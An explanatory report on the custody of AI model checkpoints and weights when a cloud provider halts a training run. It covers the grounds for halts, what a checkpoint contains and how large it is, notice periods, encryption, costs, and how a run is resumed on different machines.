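# Custody of model checkpoints and weights when a cloud provider halts a training run

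## Why does custody become a question when a provider stops a training run?

Companies that develop large AI models often train them on someone else's computers. While training goes smoothly, nobody has much reason to think about custody, which means practical control over the model files. Someone other than the files' owner can have that control. If the provider cuts a developer off partway through training, the half-trained model stays on the provider's disks, and the developer may be unable to reach it. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the files, hand them over or destroy them.

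### Training on rented machines

A large AI model is software whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights, which start out close to random. Many thousands of times during a training run, computers feed the model a batch of data, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. Anyone who has the resulting weights and knows the model's design can run it without repeating the training. Weights from partway through a run also work, though the model will usually be less capable.

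Large training runs last for weeks or months, and machines fail along the way, so the training software regularly saves copies of its progress, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the model's weights at that moment and usually also the optimizer state, which is the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. A developer needs the optimizer state to resume training smoothly, but not to run the model.

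Developers rent hardware because training requires so much of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The company that rents out the chips is the provider, and the developer that directs the training is the customer. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a customer of Amazon's cloud business and has committed to spend at least $110 billion with it through April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has developed a data-centre campus specifically for training and running Anthropic's models.

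Custody becomes a question when the customer loses access to storage. While the customer can copy and delete its checkpoints, it makes no practical difference that the disks are in the provider's building. Stopping a training run does not necessarily end that access. A provider can withdraw the chips and leave the storage open, in which case the run ends but the customer can still download everything. If the provider blocks the whole account, the customer loses the chips and the files together, and the weights remain on the provider's systems where the customer cannot reach them.

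Backups help the customer a good deal, but they don't remove the custody problem. Even if a developer can carry on from a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, the provider's disks still hold a copy that a thief might try to steal or a court might demand.

### Reasons for a halt

A halt is any stop that the provider imposes, whether by its own choice or because an authority has ordered it. It may begin as a suspension, where the customer loses access for a time while the contract continues. It may end in termination, after which the provider may delete what it stores. (The exact grounds and deadlines depend on the contract.)

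Providers sometimes halt training runs for financial reasons. The customer may have stopped paying or become insolvent. An insolvent customer's checkpoints may be among its most valuable remaining assets, and its creditors will want someone to look after them. The provider can also become insolvent. The customer's files are then on machines that an administrator may be trying to sell, even though the customer has done nothing wrong.

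Providers may also halt a run because of what the customer does, or seems to do, with the machines. They can cut off customers who break their terms of service. They can also act against a security threat, even when the customer is its victim, since an intruder can misuse a customer's machines without the customer's knowledge. In an early, small-scale example reported by Fortune (2016), Google warned CareSet, a healthcare research startup in Houston, that one of the startup's systems appeared to be attacking third parties. Google would block CareSet's account unless it fixed the problem or explained the traffic. The block would also cut CareSet off from the data it kept in Google's archive storage.

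Unlike CareSet, Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, apparently got no warning. Google Cloud's automated systems suspended its production account on May 19, 2026, as part of a wider action against several accounts, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). The suspension took down deployments and databases on a platform with three million users. InfoQ reported that nothing Railway did had triggered it, whereas TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* said it followed suspicious activity, but also reported Railway's complaint that Google had suspended it incorrectly. The case is only a rough guide, because Railway was not training a model and the outage lasted hours, but an automated system did lock a large customer out of its computing and its data at the same time,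 quite possibly by mistake.

Governments can also force a provider to stop a training run, through sanctions, court orders or national-security measures. Two episodes in 2026 came fairly close. In March the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign companies such as Huawei. Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule, and the company concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence projects (Fortune, 2026). Google and Amazon reached the same conclusion, according to heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. In June Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models (Fortune, 2026). Both measures concerned finished models, and neither stopped a training run. But the March designation led large providers to check, within days,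 whether they could keep serving a major customer. A broader order would have raised the same question about anything that customer had stored with them.

A provider may also want its machines back for its own use. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. In May 2026 Musk said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point", as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Under the later, amended terms in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, either side can end the contracts on 90 days' written notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless a serious breach goes uncorrected. Ninety days should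 be plenty of time to copy checkpoints, so an orderly exit hardly raises a custody problem.

Musk has also claimed a right to withdraw computing power in a less orderly way. In posts reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies taking the right steps to ensure that their AI is good for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" otherwise. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. She also noted that Anthropic had too little computing power for its users, so it may want the machines for running finished models rather than for training. But if the clause exists and allows a sudden stop, a competitor would both judge whether Anthropic had done harm and hold whatever Anthropic had stored on the machines.

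A search of the web and news coverage found no public case in which a provider halted a frontier training run (one for a model among the most capable of its day) and kept the checkpoints. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the search was small and both parties would have reasons to settle such a dispute quietly.

### Halting a run as a form of regulation

A provider might also halt a run to enforce government rules, though this is so far only a proposal. A government could require developers to hold a licence or meet safety duties before training a large model, and rely on providers to stop those who don't. Heim and colleagues give the fullest account of how providers might fit into such a system, and describe four roles for them.

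As securers, providers protect their buildings, machines and networks, which also protects the customer's weights, data and algorithms. As record keepers, they retain data on how much computing power each customer used, which investigators could consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and test whether its activity matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they deny or limit computing power to customers who break the rules.

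As an enforcer, a provider could refuse to start a run above a certain size until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also slow a run down, switch off one workload, reduce the number of chips or close the account. Heim and colleagues suggest pausing a run if it uses more computing than the developer's approvals allow, or if the developer is on the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department keeps to protect national security. They argue that the US government would need new legal authority to have providers halt runs over breaches of safety standards.

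The feasibility of these measures matters for custody. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers already do it widely. Acting against a single model is much harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which it normally cannot do. The easiest measure is therefore also the one most likely to cut the customer off from the checkpoints, along with everything else in the account.

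Mistakes are also likely. A provider that cannot read the customer's files has to infer what is running from outward signs such as power draw and traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues review research in which classifiers told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a working data centre would be messier and that even a 5% error rate might be too high given the consequences of a false report to a regulator. They want any power to halt training to come with a process for appeal and corrective action. Winning an appeal helps the developer much less if the provider has already deleted the checkpoints.

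The paper doesn't cover what a provider should do with the weights and checkpoints of a customer it has just cut off, either in its account of enforcement or in its overview of data-centre technology. It does call providers "custodians of sensitive data" and discusses at some length how they should guard weights against theft. Its case for record keeping comes closest to addressing the question, since it includes forensic work after an incident, but those records describe how the machines were used and aren't copies of the model. This is more a gap than an error, because Heim and colleagues present their proposal as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. Anyone who wanted to put the enforcement role into practice would have to fill it.

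### When the developer pauses its own run

Developers also stop training runs themselves because something has gone wrong with the model, they need the money elsewhere, or they have safety concerns. As with a halt by the provider, the chips fall idle and the latest checkpoint sits in storage, but the developer still has its login and any encryption keys. It can resume the run, copy the files to another provider or delete them without anyone's permission, unless a law or court order already requires it to keep them.

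The distinction between a voluntary pause and a stop by the provider is not always clear. A developer that stops because its provider has threatened to block it, as Google threatened CareSet, has had little choice, though it keeps access to its files. When a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, the provider and the customer are the same firm, so that firm both owns the weights and holds the disks after any stop. An outside authority might still want to preserve or freeze the files, but it would be dealing with a single company.

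### Four things to do with the files

After a halt, there are broadly four things that can happen to the checkpoints:

- The provider preserves them as evidence, with a chain of custody: a record of who held the files and when, which shows that nobody altered them.
- The provider freezes them. The files stay intact, but nobody may run, copy or move them.
- The provider returns them, by reopening the storage or sending the customer a copy.
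- The provider deletes them.

The reason for the halt influences what should happen to the checkpoints and weights. If the dispute is about a bill, returning the files once the customer pays seems the obvious outcome. If the police suspect a crime, they will want the files as evidence. A regulator that considers the model dangerous has grounds to oppose a return, since it would let the developer continue elsewhere, and might prefer a freeze or deletion. After a false alarm, the customer will want everything back quickly.

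Several of these reasons can apply at once, and the options may then conflict. Suppose a provider suspends a customer over a suspected attack, and the customer, which also owes money, goes bankrupt a week later. Investigators want the checkpoints preserved unchanged, and creditors want to sell them. The provider wants to reuse the storage, but deleting the only copy would leave the investigators without evidence and the creditors with nothing to sell.

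Files can be copied exactly, which makes this a little easier. A provider can return one copy to the customer and preserve another as evidence, or return a copy and then delete its own. Preservation and freezing only partly overlap. Evidence is of little use if no expert may examine it, and examining a model may well require copying or running it, which a strict freeze forbids. The freeze would then need an exception for investigators.

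If the provider deletes every copy of the checkpoints and weights, nobody can restore the run, and if it gives the customer a copy, it may not be able to get it back. Freezing the files first lets the provider delete them or hand them over later, after someone has worked out why the halt happened and who has a claim. In the meantime, the provider has to store and guard files that it may not be able to read, and the customer loses time on a run it may have had every right to continue.

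## What is left on the machines after the stop?

Whoever decides what happens to a stopped run's files must find them first. A large run leaves several kinds of files in several places, and its most recent progress may not have been saved to a file.

### What a checkpoint holds

The weights in a checkpoint come with a configuration, a small file that records the model's design, such as the number and width of its layers. Without this file, the weights are just long lists of numbers, although an expert could probably reconstruct much of the design from the number and length of the lists.

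The optimizer state takes more explaining. At each training step, the software computes a gradient for every weight, which is a number showing how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Developers of large language models mostly turn gradients into adjustments with an algorithm called Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps two running statistics for each weight: an average of recent gradients, m, and an average of their squares, v. Leaving out a small correction that matters early in training, each step works like this:

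- m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- the weight w becomes w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here g is the new gradient, η is the learning rate (which sets the overall step size), β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight moves in steps of nearly full size if its gradients keep the same sign, but barely moves if they keep changing sign, because m then stays small.

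A developer who has the weights but has lost m and v must restart m and v from zero. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for shrinking checkpoints, warns that this can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. Developers routinely begin fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) from weights alone, so the claim in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) that a restart cannot succeed without the optimizer state seems too strong as a general rule. But a customer that recovers only its weights should expect unstable training, and perhaps some lost progress, before the run recovers.

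*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the software ByteDance uses to save its training runs. Besides the weights and optimizer state, the software saves the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule. Without the position in the data, a resumed run might train on some text twice and skip other text. The random-number state matters most to someone who wants to repeat part of the run exactly, such as an investigator checking what the developer did.

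A large checkpoint is made up of many files. The model is too big for one GPU (the type of chip that does most of the computing), so each GPU holds a piece of it, and the software saves the pieces separately. ByteCheckpoint also keeps one global file that records where each piece belongs. Anyone preserving such a checkpoint needs all of these files, because the model is incomplete if a piece is missing, and the pieces may be hard to put together without the global file.

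### How large it is

Take a model with one trillion weights, which the field also calls parameters. Large models usually do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each. The software also keeps a more precise 32-bit "master" copy of every weight, because a single step often changes a weight by so little that a 16-bit number would round the change away. *FastPersist* (2024) counts 12 bytes per weight for the master copy and Adam's two statistics together, which gives about 14 bytes in all:

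| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

This rule assumes that the developer uses Adam, trains every weight and saves a single uncompressed copy. Real checkpoints don't always match it. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) reports the size of ordinary checkpoints for several models trained at Microsoft. One with 1.8 billion weights took 24.2 GB, close to the predicted 25.2 GB. An internal model with 8 billion weights took 274 GB, more than twice the predicted 112 GB.

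Lower precision reduces the total less than one might expect. Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, can do much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. But Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that it still treats a 32-bit copy of each weight as the authoritative one. A checkpoint that left out the 16-bit copy, which the software can rebuild by rounding, would come to 12 TB. Storing Adam's statistics as 16-bit numbers would save another 4 TB. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text, but the checkpoint still has to hold all of them.

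Someone who only wants to run the model needs the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, or about 1 TB if they round the weights to 8 bits. A thief could ignore most of the checkpoint.

### Where the state sits

During a run, the newest state exists only in the memory of the GPUs and the machines around them. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and neither the provider nor the customer can recover the progress made since the last complete save.

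Developers are used to training runs stopping unexpectedly. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) cites a training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. A sudden halt by the provider therefore need not lose more progress than an ordinary crash, provided the customer can still access its last checkpoint.

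Whether it can depends on where the checkpoint is and on what the provider has done:

| Location | Sudden power cut | Provider stops the machine | Provider only blocks the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the GPUs and machines | Lost | Lost unless software saves it first | Intact while the job keeps running |
| Disks inside the machine | Usually intact, but tied to that machine | Customer should expect to lose them | Intact, but out of the customer's reach |
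| Disks attached over the network | Intact up to the last completed write | Intact unless they are set to disappear with the machine | Intact, but out of the customer's reach |
| Shared file systems and object storage | Intact up to the last completed write | Intact | Intact, but out of the customer's reach |

When Google Cloud stops one of its *Spot VMs*, the customer can still recover data from the machine's network disks and continues to pay for them. Disks inside the machine stay attached only for the life of the machine. If the customer has chosen to have the machine deleted instead of stopped, network disks marked for automatic deletion are deleted with it. Object storage keeps files independently of any particular machine.

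Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's developers use local disks for debugging and network storage for serious runs. A frontier developer would probably do the same, so its checkpoints should survive a stopped machine. A blocked login harms the customer more than a stopped machine does, even though it destroys nothing. The job may even keep running until it tries to write to storage with credentials that no longer work.

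The newest checkpoint may also be incomplete. Many systems avoid holding up training by copying the state into ordinary memory and then writing it to storage in the background. If the machines stop during the write, some pieces will be missing and the previous checkpoint will be the last usable one.

### Why minutes of warning matter

With enough warning, the customer's software can save the current state before the machines stop. Cloud companies publish notice periods for spot machines, which they rent out at a discount but can take back at any time. A frontier developer would more likely train on reserved machines under a negotiated contract, but the published periods give some idea of what providers' systems do by default.

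Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives two minutes' notice before interrupting a Spot Instance and recommends that customers' software check for the notice every five seconds, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* warns that the machine may stop before the notice arrives. Google Cloud allows up to 30 seconds for shutdown. Customers can request another 120 seconds when they create the machine, though this option is still in preview. Microsoft tries to give up to 30 seconds' notice, according to its *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*.

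Those periods are short for saving a large model. Wan and colleagues found that saving a model with 175 billion weights from 4,096 GPUs to network storage could take 200 seconds on average, longer than even Google's longest option of 150 seconds in total. At 14 bytes per weight, that checkpoint held about 2.5 TB, so the system wrote roughly 12 GB per second. At the same speed, the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take 19 minutes.

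That estimate is pessimistic for a current cluster. More machines can write in parallel, and ByteCheckpoint saved checkpoints up to ten times faster than the open-source systems it was compared with. To finish in two minutes, the trillion-weight run would need to write about 117 GB per second, which a well-built cluster may be able to do. Finishing in 30 seconds would take 467 GB per second.

Reserved machines usually come with more warning. AWS rents out blocks of GPUs for fixed periods and, according to its *Monitor Capacity Blocks using EventBridge*, sends a message ten minutes before the machines begin to shut down at the end of the period. When AWS launched the service, it described this message as a chance for customers to save a checkpoint. Google Cloud gives an hour's notice for standard GPU machines.

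These notices all apply when the provider wants its capacity back or a reservation runs out. A provider that suspects an attack has a good reason to give no warning, because an intruder could use the notice period to copy files. The halts most likely to lead to a dispute may therefore be those that give the customer no time to save.

### Could the provider save the job itself?

A provider could avoid some of this loss by saving the job itself, which Microsoft has shown is possible on a small scale. Singularity, its internal scheduler for AI jobs, can pause a job, save it and restart it on other machines without changes to the developer's code.

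Stopping all the machines at a consistent point is the difficult part, because they constantly exchange results. If one froze while another was waiting for its results, the job would hang. In Singularity, Shukla and colleagues solve this by adding two counters to the exchanges. The first counts the workers (the copies of the training program) that have received the order to stop. As soon as it rises above zero, it signals to every worker that a stop is coming. The second counts the workers that have acknowledged this signal, and when it equals the total number of workers, they can all freeze safely. If the model is split across machines, Singularity does this at the end of a training step, when no messages are in transit.

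Singularity then saves the contents of GPU and CPU memory, along with any local files the job has changed, and uploads everything to remote storage. The job later resumes from the exact instruction where it stopped. The largest test used 32 GPUs and the internal model with 8 billion weights. Moving that job to other machines took 141 seconds, including 98 seconds to transfer data. A frontier run may use a thousand times as many GPUs, and we can't tell from a test of this size whether the method would work at that scale. Singularity also has to be in place when the job starts, because it works by intercepting the program's instructions to the GPU.

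NVIDIA has since added a similar function to the software that controls its GPUs. Its cuda-checkpoint tool blocks new instructions to the GPU, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory into the machine's ordinary memory and releases the GPU. A second tool then has to save the rest of the program, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*. Stoyanov and colleagues combined cuda-checkpoint with CRIU, an open-source tool that can save a running Linux program and restore it later. For a model with 8 billion weights training on one H100 GPU, saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39.

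Their method worked only on a single machine, because cuda-checkpoint did not yet support the library that GPUs use to exchange results across machines. The restore also required the same type of GPU. Progress since then appears slow. NVIDIA's more recent *Snapshotting GPU Workers* covers a tool based on the same technique, for machines that run finished models. It lists support for several GPUs in one machine as "highly experimental" at best, and support for several machines as work in progress. Saving a frontier training run this way is probably not possible yet.

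NVIDIA's tool also requires privileged control of the operating system, which the customer normally holds on a rented virtual machine. The provider would have to install such a tool beforehand, with the customer's agreement. Unlike a normal checkpoint, a snapshot made this way also contains whatever else was in the program's memory, possibly including training data and passwords. For now, a provider that halts a large run will usually have only what the customer's own software had already saved.

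### What the provider can do with the files

Having the files on its disks doesn't necessarily mean that the provider can use them. That depends on who controls the encryption keys.

Cloud storage commonly encrypts files before writing them to disk, which is called encryption at rest. In the simplest arrangement, the provider holds the key and its systems decrypt the files for anyone with the right login. This protects the customer if someone steals a disk, but the provider is still technically able to read the files, copy them and run the model. Only its contract, the law and its internal controls restrict it from doing so.

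Much depends on where a customer-held key is stored. Many customers keep theirs in a key service that the provider operates. The customer decides who may use the key and can switch it off. The provider's storage systems can then copy the encrypted files but can't read them or run the model. The customer still has to trust that the provider built the service properly and won't override it. The customer also risks losing access to the key service if the provider blocks the whole account.

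Alternatively, the customer can keep the key on its own equipment and encrypt the checkpoints before they reach storage. The provider can then store, copy or delete the files, but it can't read them or run the model. It can still guess the model's size, because encryption barely changes the length of a file. A set of encrypted files totalling 14 TB, for example, might well be a checkpoint of a model with about a trillion weights.

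Even under this arrangement, a provider with control of the machine could in principle copy the weights or the encryption key from memory during training. The GPUs need the weights in readable form to compute with them, and the machine needs the key to encrypt new checkpoints.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor and GPU isolate the memory a job uses, so that even the provider's administrative software can't read it. The customer first checks a report called an attestation, which shows what software the machine has started. The hardware signs the report with a secret the manufacturer built in, so the provider can't easily forge it. If the report is as expected, the customer sends the key to the protected part of the machine. The provider can still switch the machine off and keep or copy the encrypted files, but it can't read the weights or run them elsewhere unless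 the hardware has a flaw or the customer has stored an unprotected copy.

This protection also makes it harder to save a job from outside. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that cuda-checkpoint did not work in this mode. The reply confirms that moving a running job to another machine wasn't supported either, because a malicious owner of the infrastructure could move the customer's data to its own machine. The thread is short and undated, so the limitation may no longer exist. But the reason for it applies generally, since a provider that can save a running job in readable form can also take the job's contents. A snapshot encrypted with a customer-held key would avoid this, but the customer would have to set it up before the halt.

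Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could also let customers prove details of a run without revealing sensitive data, though they say this still needs research. If it worked, a customer could answer some of a regulator's questions after a halt without handing over the weights.

### Copies that are easy to forget

The folder with the latest checkpoint is unlikely to contain the only copy of the weights. Developers keep checkpoints from earlier steps in case a later one is damaged or the training goes wrong. Storage systems commonly keep several copies of each file on different disks so that one failure doesn't destroy it. Backups or a recovery period may also preserve files that the customer believes it has deleted.

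Other copies come from using the model while it is still in training. Developers regularly load checkpoints onto separate machines to test them or to begin the next stage of training. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs at ByteDance had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of GPUs. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume a training run, 13,080 times to move to another stage and 19,844 times for evaluation. These numbers suggest that checkpoints are loaded onto other machines far more often than back into the original run, though they don't show how many copies remained afterwards. ByteDance's older method also uploaded a new, rearranged copy to storage each time.

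Software that saves whole programs can leave more copies behind. Besides saving jobs on command, Singularity takes snapshots at regular intervals and puts them in remote storage. NVIDIA's snapshot tool has a setting that keeps a saved copy of a running model server after the customer deletes the deployment it came from.

A provider that stops the training machines may leave an evaluation server running with a recent copy of the model. The customer probably knows where most of the copies are, and the provider can see which machines and storage the account has been using. If the two are no longer communicating, the provider may have to list the copies on its own, from file sizes, dates and access records, without being able to open the files.

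## What does it cost to stop, keep and resume a run?

Storing even a very large checkpoint is cheap. Halting a run is expensive mainly because the cluster can cost millions of dollars a day, even when idle.

### A cost model

When a provider halts a run, the customer loses the work done since the last checkpoint it can reach, and reserved machines stand idle. Someone pays to store the saved files and, if the run moves elsewhere, to transfer them. Engineers then have to get the run going again.

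In this example, a model with a trillion weights and a 14 TB checkpoint is training on 50,000 chips when the provider halts it for 30 days. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so the ones here are round assumptions: $2.50 per chip per hour, $23 to store a terabyte for a month, $90 to move a terabyte out of the provider's cloud, and $2,000 per engineer per day.

| Cost | Calculation | Result |
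|---|---|---|
| Lost work | 50,000 chips × $2.50 × 5 minutes | about $10,000 |
| Idle machines | 50,000 chips × $2.50 × 720 hours | $90 million |
| Storage | 14 TB × $23 × 1 month | $322 |
| Transfer | 14 TB × $90 | $1,260 |
| Engineering | 100 people × 10 days × $2,000 | $2 million |

Idle machines make up about 98% of the total cost. They would still be by far the largest expense if any of the prices doubled or halved.

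The figure for lost work assumes the software saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, so a halt at a random moment loses five minutes of training on average. The true figure is slightly higher, because a checkpoint isn't usable until the save has finished. A cluster this large would probably have to save about that often anyway. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, the rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 run (one every three hours on 16,000 GPUs) would mean about one an hour on 50,000. Newer hardware may be more reliable, so this is a rough estimate.

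Lost work becomes much more expensive if the customer can't reach its newest checkpoint. If its only backup outside the provider's cloud is a week old, repeating that week would cost $21 million. If it has no backup and the provider deletes everything after 60 days of training, getting back to the same point would cost $180 million. Copying a checkpoint to a second provider every day would limit the loss to about a day's training, or $3 million. The daily copies would cost $1,260 a day in transfer fees, plus a little for storage, and each would take about three hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

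Storing a single checkpoint for ten years would cost about $39,000, the price of 19 minutes on the cluster. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance has to keep all its checkpoint files to trace what happened in a run, and that it moves older ones from fast to slower disks. Storing a thousand checkpoints of 14 TB each would cost $322,000 a month at the assumed price, still less than three hours of the cluster's time. Storage costs therefore give a provider little reason to delete a customer's files quickly.

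The cost model leaves out security and delay, which are hard to estimate. Guarding the stored files against theft may cost far more than the disks. The customer also releases its model later than planned, and a month's delay might matter more than the rent to a company racing its competitors.

### Who pays

The customer bears the cost of the lost work because it has already paid for the machine time. If the contract still requires the customer to pay rent during the halt, the provider loses nothing by leaving the machines idle. Otherwise, the provider loses $3 million a day until it finds another tenant, and the customer may then have no machines to come back to.

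The provider pays for storage at first, since the files are on its disks. It can bill the customer, though an insolvent customer may never pay. The customer's staff, who know the training software, do most of the engineering work, but the provider's engineers may also have to restore the machines and the network.

The customer normally pays the old provider's transfer fees, unless a competitor offers to cover them. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs for AI, began paying the fees for a new customer's initial move in November 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *CoreWeave Launches Zero Egress Migration Program to Eliminate Data Transfer Costs* (2025). CoreWeave claims that this saves customers more than a million dollars on a typical migration. This is a sales claim, but it gives some idea of how much data such customers move, since a million dollars at $90 per terabyte would pay to transfer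 about 11,000 TB, or nearly 800 checkpoints of the size in the example. The offer does little for a customer whose old provider has blocked its account, because the customer can't get the files out.

Whoever decides how long the halt lasts may bear few of these costs. A provider that still collects rent while it investigates a false alarm has less financial reason to hurry than its customer. A government that orders a halt pays none of the five costs directly, unless a court later makes it compensate someone.

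### Fitting the checkpoint onto different machines

If the customer gets the same machines back, they can load the checkpoint and carry on. Wan and colleagues report that loading a 405-billion-weight model onto 8,960 GPUs took 129 seconds. They also report that in a production run of a 175-billion-weight model, the loss, a measure of the model's error, was exactly the same before and after a restart.

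A new provider may have a different number of machines, or connect them differently. The software then has to divide the model again, which developers call resharding. Suppose eight GPUs each saved 150 rows of a 1,200-row table of weights, and the customer now has six GPUs, each of which needs 200 rows. The second GPU needs rows 201 to 400, so it must read the last 100 rows of the second file and the first 100 rows of the third. A frontier model has many such tables, and the software may have divided them by rows, columns and layers at once.

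ByteDance's ByteCheckpoint does this while it loads the files. Each GPU's program uses the checkpoint's global file to find the saved pieces that overlap with the part it needs. That file records where each piece began in its table and how far it extended. A coordinating program then divides up the reading so that several machines don't all fetch the same piece, and the GPUs pass the pieces to one another.

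In a test with a 70-billion-weight model, ByteCheckpoint moved the weights and optimizer state from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800 in 62 seconds. Including the position in the training data raised the time to 401 seconds, because the software also had to split up text that some machines had read but not yet used. In the worked example, 401 seconds of the whole cluster's time would cost about $14,000. ByteDance's older method ran a separate job, averaging 31 minutes, to rewrite the checkpoint before training could resume.

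*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) first converts the checkpoint into a common format. For each table of weights, the format has one file for the 32-bit weights and one for each of Adam's two statistics. The software works out how the original run divided the table and reassembles it. It keeps one copy if several GPUs held identical copies, joins the fragments if each GPU held a fragment, and averages the copies if the GPUs had updated them independently. The new machines can then load whatever slices they need. The common format also saves programming work. Converting directly between ten ways of dividing a model would take 90 converters, while a common format needs only 20, one in and one out for each way.

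Lian and colleagues saved a small model with 350 million weights after 100 training steps and resumed it in ten other arrangements, some with fewer GPUs. They report that the loss differed from the original run's by no more than 0.02, but their detailed results include gaps of up to 0.08 at step 180, when the original run's loss was 7.42. These gaps are still small, and by step 200 five of the resumed runs had a higher loss than the original and five had a lower one, so changing the arrangement doesn't appear to have systematically harmed training. Converting and loading a checkpoint took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as loading it normally.

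The method has also worked on much larger models. Lian and colleagues used it to resume BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, at step 94,767, and Microsoft used it in training its Phi-3 models. Together with ByteDance's results, this suggests that a different number of GPUs is no longer a serious obstacle to resuming a run, provided the customer's software saves checkpoints in a suitable format.

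### What else a move requires

Changing the type of chip is harder, and neither paper tests it beyond NVIDIA's GPUs. The numbers in a checkpoint don't depend on the chip that produced them. Because Lian and colleagues keep the 32-bit values, a run can also switch between the two common 16-bit formats when it resumes. But the training program is chip-specific, so a customer moving from NVIDIA GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips would have to adapt the code that does the arithmetic and passes results between machines, unless it already had a version for both. It would then need to check that small differences in rounding didn't disturb the training.

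That work could take weeks. In the worked example, 100 engineers cost $1 million for a five-day week, while the cluster costs $21 million for seven days. A customer that has to adapt its software would benefit from testing it on a few machines before paying for 50,000.

The training data also has to reach the new machines. Wan and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 59 TB, which would take 13 hours to move at 10 gigabits per second. Video takes up far more space, and moving 10,000 TB at that speed would take three months, so a customer would need a much faster connection or a copy already stored elsewhere.

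Finding free chips may be the slowest part, because few providers are likely to have 50,000 of them idle. Resharding would let the customer resume on fewer, but a run with 30 days left on 50,000 chips would need at least 150 days on 10,000. The total rent would stay about the same, but the model would be four months late. Some models are also too large to fit into the combined memory of a much smaller cluster.

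All of this assumes the customer can still access its training code, configuration and records. If those are also in the blocked account, the customer might need a long time to start using a checkpoint stored elsewhere.

### Railway's nine minutes and eight hours

Getting back into a suspended account doesn't mean that everything in it works. Google Cloud's suspension of the hosting company Railway is a useful example, because Railway published a detailed timeline. In Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, the suspension begins at 22:20 UTC, and access to the account returns at 22:29, nine minutes later. (The lockout may have lasted nearer 20 minutes, because the same timeline has Railway's monitoring detecting failures at 22:10 and staff identifying the suspension at 22:19.)

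When access returned, all of the virtual machines were still stopped and the disks were inaccessible. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. The machines began to recover only at 01:30, and the network was working again at 01:38. Railway then held back its customers' queued software updates so that they wouldn't overwhelm its systems. It considered the outage over at 06:14, about eight hours after it began, and kept watching for problems until 07:58.

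Railway's data survived, but InfoQ reported that customers couldn't retrieve their backups during the outage because they could only reach them through Railway's dashboard and API, which were both down. Railway's machines at Amazon and in its own data centres kept running, but visitors lost access to them once temporary copies of the routing information expired, because the system that supplied it was in the suspended Google account. A developer could make a similar mistake by storing checkpoints with a second provider but leaving the encryption keys, or the only list of where the checkpoint pieces are, with the first.

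Google's account is less clear. TechRadar reported, without naming a spokesperson, that Google had detected a surge in abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned affected users that it might lock them out. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google contacted no individual customers before it acted. Both accounts could be true if Google warned other customers but not Railway, or if its warning never reached the right person. TechRadar also cites a report that Railway spends an eight-figure sum with Google Cloud each year. Being such a large customer may have helped Railway regain access quickly, but it didn't prevent the suspension.

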